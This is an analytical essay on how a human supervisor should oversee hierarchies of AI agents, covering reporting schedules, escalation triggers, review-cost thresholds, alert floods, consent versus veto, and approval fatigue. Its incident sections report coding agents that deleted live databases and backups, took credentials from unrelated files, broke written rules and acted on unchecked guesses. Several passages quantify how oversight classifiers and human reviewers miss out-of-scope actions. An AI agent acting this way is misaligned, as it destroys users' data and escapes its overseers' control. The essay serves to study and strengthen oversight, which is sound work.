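(The averages leave out ten sessions in which the operator turned the prompts off at some point.)

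The starting value influenced people's choices. Operators who started at 30 or 45 seconds tended to lengthen the interval if they changed it at all, and those who started at 120 tended to shorten it, but the typical setting stayed close to the starting value. Performance also depended on the starting value. Operators found the fewest targets and tracked them worst when they started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45.

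Unlike in the first experiment, workload didn't differ significantly between the three starting intervals, whether measured by the share of time operators were busy or by their own ratings, which averaged between 2.7 and 2.8 out of 5. Clare and colleagues concluded that the dial had let operators regulate their workload, although it didn't improve performance overall.

The starting interval also had no significant effect on how often, on average, operators opened the planning screen. Yet operators who started with the most frequent prompts did worst at finding and tracking targets. One possible explanation is that a prompt takes attention even when the operator ignores it. If so, a supervisor who skips most of an agent's reports would still benefit from receiving fewer.

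In an earlier report on the follow-up, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere and Clare (2010) found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. The best interval therefore depended on whether destroying or tracking targets mattered more.

These were short simulations with four vehicles, so the 45-second interval should not be applied directly to office work. The effect of the starting value is more likely to carry over, since operators did not change the dial setting in 33 of the 87 sessions. Many supervisors will probably keep the default interval in an agent tool, so it is worth calculating rather than guessing.

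### How reporting delays add up

So far, the supervisor has checked the workers directly. But in the shop's hierarchy, news from a worker takes three reports to reach the supervisor. Suppose every agent reports every four hours and nobody has coordinated the schedules.

A problem that starts at a random moment goes unreported for up to four hours, or two hours on average, until the worker's next report. Waiting for the lead agent's report adds another two hours on average, and waiting for the orchestrating agent's report adds two more. The average detection delay is therefore six hours, and the maximum is twelve. If the three delays are independent, one problem in six takes more than eight hours to reach the supervisor.

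An interval of "four hours" can thus be misleading. At the rates assumed earlier, twenty workers lose 24 minutes of work per hour for every hour of average delay, so they lose 48 minutes per hour with a two-hour delay and 144 with a six-hour delay.

Coordinating the schedules would remove most of the extra delay without more frequent reports. If the workers report at 12:00, the lead agents at 12:10 and the orchestrating agent at 12:20, and again every four hours, the average delay is two hours and twenty minutes and the worst is four hours and twenty minutes. If the order is reversed, so that the orchestrating agent reports at 12:00, the lead agents at 12:10 and the workers at 12:20, each report arrives ten minutes after the agent receiving it has sent its own, and the average delay rises to nine hours and forty minutes.

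Another solution is for the lower levels to report more often, since only the orchestrating agent's reports take up the supervisor's time. If the workers and lead agents report every ten minutes and the orchestrating agent reports every four hours, the average delay is two hours and ten minutes, even if nobody coordinates the schedules. The lead agents would have to process 24 times as many reports, which uses computing power and could distract them from their other work. More frequent reporting also helps only if each agent recognises the problem and passes it on.

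For an urgent problem, even two hours may be too long to wait. A worker or monitoring program that detects one should alert the supervisor without waiting for the next scheduled report. Even then, the damage can continue while the supervisor reads the alert, decides what to do and stops the agents.

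## Which events should agents refer to a person?

Taylor's *Shop Management* (1911) proposes the "exception principle" for managers who have too much to read. An assistant goes through short summaries of the whole business and marks whatever departs from past averages or set standards, so the manager can see in a few minutes how things are going. Taylor contrasts this with a manager who has "an ocean of letters and reports" on his desk and initials every one because he thinks it keeps him in touch.

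Taylor wanted the assistant to mark especially good results as well as bad ones. That is sensible with AI agents too, because a worker that copies the shop's records in a tenth of the usual time may have found a better method, or it may be skipping damaged records. Taylor also thought the manager should use the time he saves to think about policy and study "the character and fitness of the important men under him". For the shop's supervisor, that would mean checking how well the lead agents do their jobs.

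### How much should the lower levels know?

The exception principle works only if subordinates can handle everything they don't refer. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, models how much they should know. Production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers, who in turn pass on what they can't solve. If workers know more, they refer fewer problems and take up less of the specialists' time, but the firm pays to teach workers things they rarely use.

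Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and solves a share F of these problems, and a problem solver spends h hours on each problem referred. One problem solver can then serve 1/(h(1 − F)) workers. If h is ten minutes, that is 30 workers when they solve 80% of their problems and 60 when they solve 90%.

The shop's supervisor faces the same tradeoff when writing instructions. Suppose the move takes five days and the workers meet 40 unfamiliar cases a day. Half are of the most common kind, a quarter of the next most common, an eighth of the next, and so on. Writing and testing an instruction for one kind of case takes the supervisor 30 minutes, and answering a referred case takes ten. The instruction for the most common kind saves 1,000 minutes of answers over the five days. The sixth saves 31 minutes, just more than it takes to write, and the seventh would save only 16. With six instructions,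 the workers refer about three cases in the whole move. Fewer instructions are worth writing when answers take less time. If each answer took two minutes, only three instructions would be worth writing, and the workers would refer five cases a day.

Garicano's firm has to train each worker separately, but one written instruction can serve all twenty AI agents if it reaches them. This favours letting the lowest-level agents handle more events themselves.

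The model also assumes that a worker who can't solve a problem knows this and passes it on, but an agent may produce a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. And the model sorts problems by how common or difficult they are, not by how much damage a mistake would do, so deleting a database would count as an easy problem.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database this way in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found that some credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token and found one for managing web domains in an unrelated file. It then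 used the token to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

The volume held live data. Deleting it took nine seconds and also removed the backups kept with it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The data still seemed lost when Crane wrote, but Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company later recovered all of it.

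When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced its action, though this one fits the commands it ran. In any case, no person saw the decision before it took effect.

### Six kinds of trigger

**Irreversible actions** are the most obvious events to refer to a person. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* reports that IMDA's framework also covers outlier behaviour. In the shop, a worker agent would have to ask a person before deleting any database table that has no backup.

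But an agent can't always tell what is irreversible. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its dashboard, but the same deletion took effect immediately if made through its API. The agent also broke written rules against destructive commands. Crane therefore argues that the software carrying out the action must enforce the check, and that the agent must not be able to confirm the action itself. Even then, referring irreversible actions to a person doesn't prevent damage that builds up through reversible steps, such as a week of wrong delivery dates that nobody corrects until parcels arrive late.

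**Spending limits** are easier to enforce because a program can measure spending exactly. Foster lists runaway use of resources among the recurring failures of deployed agents. The shop could give the copying team $200 a day for computing and have it stop and ask once it has spent that amount. The limit has to apply to the whole team, since five workers with separate limits of $200 could spend $1,000 without any of them asking. But spending is a poor guide to harm, since the command that deleted PocketOS's data cost almost nothing.

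An agent that **leaves its assigned scope** should also refer the matter to a person. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which a model took initiative in a way the user did not intend. Agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. The PocketOS agent left its scope at least twice, when it took a token from an unrelated file and when it deleted something outside the staging environment.

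An agent that doesn't realize it has left its assigned scope won't report it. Narrow permissions help because the system refuses the out-of-scope command and can alert the supervisor to the attempt. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its setup process made it easier to create a token with access to everything. Narrow permissions also can't reveal harm within the scope. For example, they wouldn't flag the workers who copy delivery dates in the wrong format, because those workers are doing their assigned job.

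**Low confidence** is the trigger that depends most on the agent's own judgment. Suppose a worker has to match 1,000 old orders to customers and must refer any match it is less than 80% confident in. It reports 95% confidence in 900 matches and 60% in the other 100. Even if these figures are exactly right, the trigger catches only 40 of the 85 errors, because 45 of the confident matches are also wrong. If the worker is really right in only 85% of the confident cases, 135 errors get through, and the supervisor still receives the same 100 questions.

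Asking a second agent can expose some of these errors. The shop might have two agents read each damaged delivery date and escalate any **disagreement between agents**. If each misreads 5% of the dates and their errors are independent, both misread only 0.25%. But agents that run on the same model and follow the same instructions may well make the same mistakes. If half of each agent's errors come from an ambiguous instruction that both read the same way, they agree on a wrong date at least 2.5% of the time, at least ten times as often. Agreement is better evidence if one agent checks by a different method, such as comparing the dates with the courier's records.

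**Repeated failure** is a sign that an agent is stuck. A worker that has failed three times to open a file should ask for help rather than keep trying. This trigger would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent's workaround succeeded. A stricter version would treat even the first attempt to get around a refused permission or a failed login as an exception.

All six triggers have trouble with confident error, where an agent is wrong but can't see any sign of it. Antipov (July 2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that an agent running the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. A better model had not removed the problem. The remaining remedies don't depend on the agent's doubts: permissions that rule out the action, delays that allow someone to undo it, and checks by a person or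 program with separate information.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A trigger still needs a threshold, and a short calculation shows where to put it. Suppose an action has a probability p of causing harm, and the harm would cost L. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. A review costs c and has a probability r of preventing the harm. With a review, the expected cost is therefore c + p(1 − r)L. The review is worthwhile if

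c + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p·r·L > c.

Equivalently, the agent should escalate when p is greater than c/(rL). This kind of reasoning goes back at least to 1999, when, as Wang and colleagues note, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz argued that software should weigh benefits and drawbacks when deciding whether to act or to involve its user.

Suppose a five-minute review costs the shop $5 and prevents harm 80% of the time. If a wrong postcode correction costs $20, a worker should ask only when its chance of error is above 31%. If wrongly deleting a table with no backup costs $50,000, it should ask when that chance is above 1 in 8,000. A single confidence threshold would therefore be badly wrong for most actions.

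Nobody can reliably tell whether an agent's chance of error is 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 80,000. The shop should therefore require a review of every action of the most damaging types, rather than rely on an estimate of that chance. The low-confidence trigger is better suited to actions such as correcting postcodes, where a rough estimate is enough and a mistake does little harm.

The shop can also reduce L. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began to hold every deletion for 48 hours, however the command arrived. If restoring a wrongly deleted table takes the shop only an hour of work, worth say $60, the threshold rises to about 10%, and most deletions need no review. L falls this far only if somebody notices the mistake within the 48 hours.

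The probability r depends heavily on what the request contains. If it gives only the volume's identification code, the supervisor can't tell whether the volume holds live data, and r might be 5%. The rule then permits deletion without review unless the chance of error exceeds 1 in 500, because the review is less useful, not because the deletion is safer. In that case the supervisor should improve the request or forbid the action. A request that showed the database's name and the number of orders added in the past hour would make a mistake much easier to spot.

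Reviews can also do harm. If the reviewer wrongly refuses a harmless action with probability f, and each such refusal causes a loss of B, the right-hand side of the rule becomes c + (1 − p)fB. The term c should also include the agent's waiting time and the delay to everything else in the supervisor's queue. And r falls if the supervisor has so many requests that each gets only a glance.

### Why most alerts are false

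Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions a day and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A detector that catches 90% of harmful actions finds nine of the ten. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless actions, it raises about 100 false alarms. The supervisor then gets about 109 alerts a day, nine of them real, and needs about nine hours to review them at five minutes each.

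If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the supervisor would get 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them real, and could review them in about an hour and a half. A detector that instead caught all ten harmful actions but still flagged 1% of the harmless ones would leave the supervisor with 110 alerts a day.

Anthropic has published comparable figures for Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an automatic classifier checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the classifier replaces permission prompts on several subscription plans. A summary by gu-log (2026) gives the figures. The first stage of the classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the full process wrongly flagged 0.4%. Of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%.

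The table applies these rates to the shop, as if every flagged action went to the supervisor. (In Claude Code, the classifier is there to spare the user such interruptions.)

| Detector | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 90% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |
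| Claude Code, first stage only | 9 | 849 | 1% | 72 hours |
| Claude Code, full process | 8 | 40 | 17% | 4 hours |

The full process misses about one more harmful action a day than the first stage alone, but it cuts review time from 72 hours to four. It is clearly the better choice for one supervisor, who could not review 858 alerts a day. The 17% is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

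A classifier's catch rate also depends on which actions it has to judge. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with human verification. Ordinary work contains fewer such cases, so the 81% doesn't predict the shop's overall miss rate. But a staging database beside a live one is such a case, and the supervisor shouldn't assume that a classifier's average catch rate applies to it.

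As agents improve, false alarms make up a larger share of alerts. If only 1 in 10,000 actions were harmful, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would still send about 101 alerts a day, but on average fewer than one would be real. The supervisor would soon learn to expect a false alarm. Adding triggers also increases the number of false alarms. Six triggers that each flag a different 0.1% of harmless actions would produce a total of 60 false alarms a day.

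### Limits from process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have had to decide how many alarms one operator can handle. Two widely used sets of limits come from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard of the International Society of Automation.

Under EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation is very likely to be acceptable. One every five minutes is manageable, one every two minutes is likely to be too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. ISA-18.2 gives similar figures, with about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Floods have contributed to serious accidents.

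If the shop's 109 daily alerts all arrived during an eight-hour working day, the supervisor would get almost 14 an hour, which is above the ISA limit. Nineteen alerts a day would be between two and three an hour. But if the agents work through the night, about two thirds of the alerts arrive while the supervisor is away, so about 73 of the 109 would be waiting in the morning.

These limits are probably too high for agents. A plant operator may recognise an alarm at once and know the response, but a supervisor may need five minutes to understand an agent's request. Six such requests an hour would take half of the supervisor's time, and twelve would take all of it. The supervisor in the earlier example, who already spends 49 minutes an hour on scheduled checks, could handle only two.

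ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as indicating a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. By that standard, a message that a worker has finished its batch belongs in a scheduled report. So does a warning about something the supervisor can't change, because r is then zero. If one fault in the old database stops all twenty workers, the supervisor needs a single alert that gives the cause and the number of workers affected.

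### How long should an agent look for an answer?

Many escalations are plain questions. A worker may not know whether the old system wrote 3 April as 03/04 or 04/03. The answer may be in the shop's records, where the worker could find it without interrupting the supervisor. Wang and colleagues modelled several agents sharing one person and worked out when an agent should stop searching and ask.

In their model, the answer is in the records with probability p. (This is a different p from the probability of harm above.) If it is there, each search finds it with probability α. Every failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there at all. After k failures, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the next search will succeed:

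q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, 8% after three, 4% after four and 2% after five.

Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy for an agent with no other work to do has two thresholds, both measured in failed searches. One sets when the agent should ask a person, and the other sets when it should stop searching while it waits for the answer. They differ because sending the question interrupts the person. A successful search before that point avoids the interruption, while a later one can save only the time the person would spend answering and the agent would spend waiting.

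In their numerical example, each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time. An agent that has asked should keep searching until five searches have failed, whatever the interruption cost. When it should ask depends on that cost:

| Cost of interrupting the person | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
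| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

Whether a fixed rule such as "ask after three failures" is right depends on how much an interruption disrupts the supervisor. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. So asking few questions is not a sign that an agent is using the supervisor's time well.

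### Which question should the supervisor answer first?

Wang and colleagues used a small example to show that a person can't always choose the best question to answer by having each agent score the urgency of its own question and picking the highest score. Task A incurs a penalty of 4 for each period of delay, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its answer. Task B incurs a penalty of 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance of finding its answer. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total penalty of 6.10 instead of 6.14.

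Adding a third task can change which of the first two the person should answer first. Task C costs 0.5 for each period of delay and has no answer in the records. With C in the queue, the person should answer B before A, which gives an expected cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. While the person deals with B, the agent working on A will probably find the answer itself, and the person can then turn to C. A score based on each task alone can't produce this change in order, because nothing about A or B has changed. Something with information about the whole queue, such as the orchestrating agent or a scheduling program, has to set the order.

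Wang and colleagues found that their full method, which allows for these delays, saved 18.2% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 28.7% compared with searching once and then asking, and 30.6% compared with asking in random order. With three or four tasks, it beat a policy that plans each task carefully but ignores the delay to other tasks by only 1.1% on average. With 48 tasks, the advantage reached 12.1%. A supervisor with four lead agents would therefore get most of the benefit from sensible rules for each agent, while one who answers dozens of agents directly has more reason to coordinate their questions.

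The model treats every human answer as correct, so it doesn't account for the hurried supervisor who tells a worker to use the wrong date format. It also doesn't account for agents that act on a guess, as the PocketOS agent reported doing. The method is therefore suited to ordering questions from agents that have already recognised that they lack information. Warnings of possible harm need a separate queue, which the supervisor clears first.

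## Is it safer to approve every action or to veto exceptions?

When an agent refers an action to the supervisor, it needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. Under management by consent, it waits for approval. Under management by exception, in the sense that automation researchers use, it announces the action and goes ahead unless the supervisor vetoes it in time. (Taylor's subordinates had more freedom, since they did routine work without announcing it.)

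Suppose a worker in the shop wants to delete a table at 13:00, while the supervisor is at lunch until 13:30. Under consent, the worker has to wait half an hour for approval, whereas under exception with a ten-minute veto window, it can delete the table at 13:10, before the supervisor returns.

A short calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. With p, L, c and r as in the escalation rule (the chance and cost of harm, and the cost and success rate of a review), let w be the cost of making the agent wait, and a the share of veto requests that the supervisor looks at before the window closes. Consent then costs c + w + p(1 − r)L per action. Exception costs ac + p(1 − ar)L, because the supervisor spends time on, and can stop, only the actions seen in time. Consent is cheaper when

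(1 − a)(prL − c) > w.

Suppose a deletion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a $50,000 mistake, and a $5 review prevents the mistake 80% of the time. If the supervisor sees only one in five veto requests before the window closes, requiring approval is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than $28 per deletion. If the supervisor still sees one in five but a review prevents the mistake only 15% of the time, that limit falls to $2. If the supervisor always looks in time, requiring approval has no advantage over allowing a veto. Requiring approval therefore helps most when supervisors are slow to respond but review carefully.

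### Two experiments with simulated drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two arrangements in a simulation in which one operator directed vehicles searching for targets. They varied the level of automation and the accuracy of the software's advice. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, report that management by consent (approving every action) had clear performance advantages over both management by exception (vetoing exceptions) and manual control.

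Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, found that exception did best on several measures. Twelve people, nine of them air force officers or officer trainees, each ran four simulated drones that had to destroy 19 targets in 30 minutes. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation:

| Level | What the software did | What the operator did |
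|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | Armed and fired each weapon |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | Armed and fired each weapon |
| Active | Also marked busy periods ahead and suggested postponing targets | Armed and fired each weapon |
| Super active | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired by itself | Could veto each action, with up to 30 seconds' notice |

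Each operator did one session with seven unexpected events and one with 13. Some events were orders to spare a target. Operators destroyed some of these targets by mistake, and they are described as "friendly" in the study's summary.

In the busier session, the veto group scored significantly higher than the active group, though not than the other two. Its drones also spent the least time waiting for attention. But its members destroyed more targets by mistake than the passive and active groups did. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to complacency, because the operators let the software fire without watching it closely. (The US Army's Patriot missile system, which has shot down friendly aircraft, often ran at a similar level of automation.)

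This is weak evidence against the veto. Operators made only eight mistaken strikes in the whole experiment, the manual group made the most, and the differences between levels were far from significant (p = 0.878). The scoring also gives only weak support for the veto. A mistaken strike lost the operator 45 points, the value of an average target, so destroying one more correct target made up for it, which few real commanders would accept.

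The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Nobody in the 2005 experiment worked under strict consent, where the software proposes a strike and carries it out once the operator agrees. The active group came closest, but it did poorly because of a different feature, software that marked busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead. Operators responded by asking permission to postpone targets. The chance of approval fell from 86% with 15 minutes' notice to about 12% with one minute's. Operators knew only that early requests did better, and they often kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to their design.

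The accuracy of the software probably matters too, because an approval step helps more when the machine's proposals are often wrong. Ruff and colleagues varied the accuracy, so their operators sometimes had bad advice to catch. In the 2005 experiment, the software followed its firing rules correctly and hit the wrong target only when an operator had failed to act on a new order.

The veto group correctly called off an action 13 times but used the veto button only five times. In most of the other eight cases, the operators removed the target from the drone's plan, even though this took more steps. They seem to have seen planning as their job and firing as the machine's. A supervisor of AI agents may likewise be better at correcting a worker's task list than at stopping its next command.

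At every level of automation, between 63% and 72% of the drones' waiting time arose because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. An unnoticed request delays the action under consent but lets it through under exception. Thirty seconds to veto an action would be far too short for a supervisor who is busy 81% of the time, like the one with seven agents in the earlier example.

Better displays can help operators notice faults. Porat and colleagues had five experienced operators each watch five drones, comparing 15 readings per drone with a paper checklist and a map. Checking one drone took five minutes. When software marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault, and showed all five drones at once, a check took two minutes and operators spotted faults in about five seconds. But they were no faster at tracing a fault to its source or at noticing that a drone had left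 its route.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Coding agents can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, mostly for harmless commands. Anthropic tested how carefully people answer in a study it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task in a specially built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different.)

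Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic classifier described earlier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, 943 commands would have been stopped, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but 5% of those it missed. A person who answers prompts this way is a poor backup for the classifier, because people are least likely to notice the commands it misses.

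The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, where people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early on. And if careless testers got through more prompts, some of the decline came from their making up a larger share of the testers who reached the fiftieth prompt.

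### Objections to the study

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Two other studies support the general picture. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports involving both. Neither study measured a catch rate, so the 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's study alone.

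The testers also faced no consequences for approving a disastrous command in a test environment, whereas the shop's supervisor could lose the orders. The supervisor would probably do better than 13.6%, though it is hard to say by how much.

Anthropic's data from real work partly address this objection. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among those in auto mode, which uses the classifier, the figure was 2.4%. However, auto mode was optional at the time, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

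The classifier's 89% probably overstates its performance too, since the commands were clearly dangerous. It missed 17% of real cases and 81% in a stress test. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in most of the misses its staff examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history.

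Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". It also advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with the classifier. The August study shows that the classifier beats people who click through prompts, but not that it beats a supervisor who gives full attention to five deletions a day.

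Consent is even harder to judge in a hierarchy. The lead agent's instruction looks like the user's to a classifier that monitors a subagent, so every task seems authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier when one agent hands a task to another, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes, to review everything it did. If this second check finds a problem, it only adds a warning to the results for the agent that assigned the task.

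### Approving plans and interrupting work

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if one in 1,000 were harmful.

More tellingly, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans and have opinions about them. Many of them probably just want a different approach, so the rejections don't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

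Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Prompts for plans and file edits give the most information because they show the user what will change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

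A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automatic check, these users would often let the agent act unchecked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between Claude Code's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something needs correcting.

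Part of the rise in interruptions may come from dropping approvals. Someone who approves every step can refuse at the next prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

A higher interruption rate also doesn't mean that people catch more dangerous actions. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Danger was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could have interrupted it unless they happened to be watching.

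Agents also decide for themselves when to consult a person. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and seeking approval or confirmation for an action only 11% of the time. These questions resemble plan reviews more than permission prompts, so people may well answer them with more care.

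### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more of the work, people practise it less and lose the skill to judge it. They watch instead of acting, so they know less about the state of the work when they have to step in. Repeated requests for approval also teach them to agree without thinking.

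The argument also applies to training, because companies that treat careless approvals as evidence of good work may train models to produce whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users of the next model would then find it even harder to stay critical.

The permission-prompt study supports the claim about repeated approvals, at least within a session. It didn't follow anyone for months, so it can't show a lasting loss of skill. Some of the evidence that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite for lasting effects comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a language model.

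The February data fit their argument less well, because experienced users interrupt almost twice as often as less experienced ones. If supervising agents simply wore people down, experienced users should interrupt less. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions did fall from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so there may have been less to correct.

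The 2005 drone experiment is also a partial counterexample. The veto group understood the current situation better than the other groups, apparently because its members had more time to look at the map. But they were no better at predicting what would happen next, and they still let the software fire at targets they should have spared.

These results support a narrower claim than the paper's. Routine approval prompts wear out people's attention, but other kinds of oversight may not. None of the data test the training loop, so it makes sense to start with remedies that change what people have to approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgment, and grouping related actions so the reviewer sees a whole unit of work. They also suggest rotating reviewers and not letting people review work whose approval benefits them. They admit that users may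 dislike systems that make them think harder.

### What the catch rate does to the threshold

The escalation rule recommends a review when the probability of harm exceeds c/(rL). Compared with a perfect reviewer, one who prevents only 13.6% of harm raises this threshold by a factor of 1/0.136, or about seven. The table shows the effect for the shop if a review costs $5:

| Reviewer | Harm prevented | Threshold for a $50,000 deletion | Threshold for a $20 postcode error |
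|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 25% |
| Assumed earlier | 80% | 1 in 8,000 | 31% |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 1 in 1,360 | Never worthwhile |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 1 in 500 | Never worthwhile |

This assumes that careless reviews cost as much as careful ones. A five-second glance at a prompt by the supervisor costs about 8 cents at the same hourly rate, so the rule justifies a glance at any $50,000 deletion with more than a 1 in 82,000 chance of being wrong. But a glance leaves 86% of the expected loss in place. By the same arithmetic, a careful review is better once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 1 in 6,750.

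Each check may also leave the reviewer with less attention for the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 actions and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer had to check all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automatic guard sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and the testers in Anthropic's study were far from perfect even at the start.

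The testers' catch rates give a less encouraging estimate for the shop. The detector with a 1% false-alarm rate sent the supervisor 109 alerts a day, nine of them real. If the supervisor caught 17% of the real ones among the first 50 alerts and 5% after that, they would stop about one harmful action a day. With the better detector, which sent only 19 alerts, they would stop one or two. Reducing the number of alerts therefore isn't enough unless the supervisor also examines each one more closely. (That may happen naturally if nearly half the alerts are real.)

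The shop should probably let an automatic check screen every action and ask for consent only for the few that nobody can undo. Those requests should show what the action will affect and whether the shop can recover it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. The supervisor also needs an option besides yes and no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes one in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can return an action to a person to change its details or add context before it runs. A veto is adequate for actions that the shop can delay until the supervisor has had time to notice a mistake. A 48-hour hold on deletions, like Railway's, allows enough time even if the supervisor is asleep when it starts.

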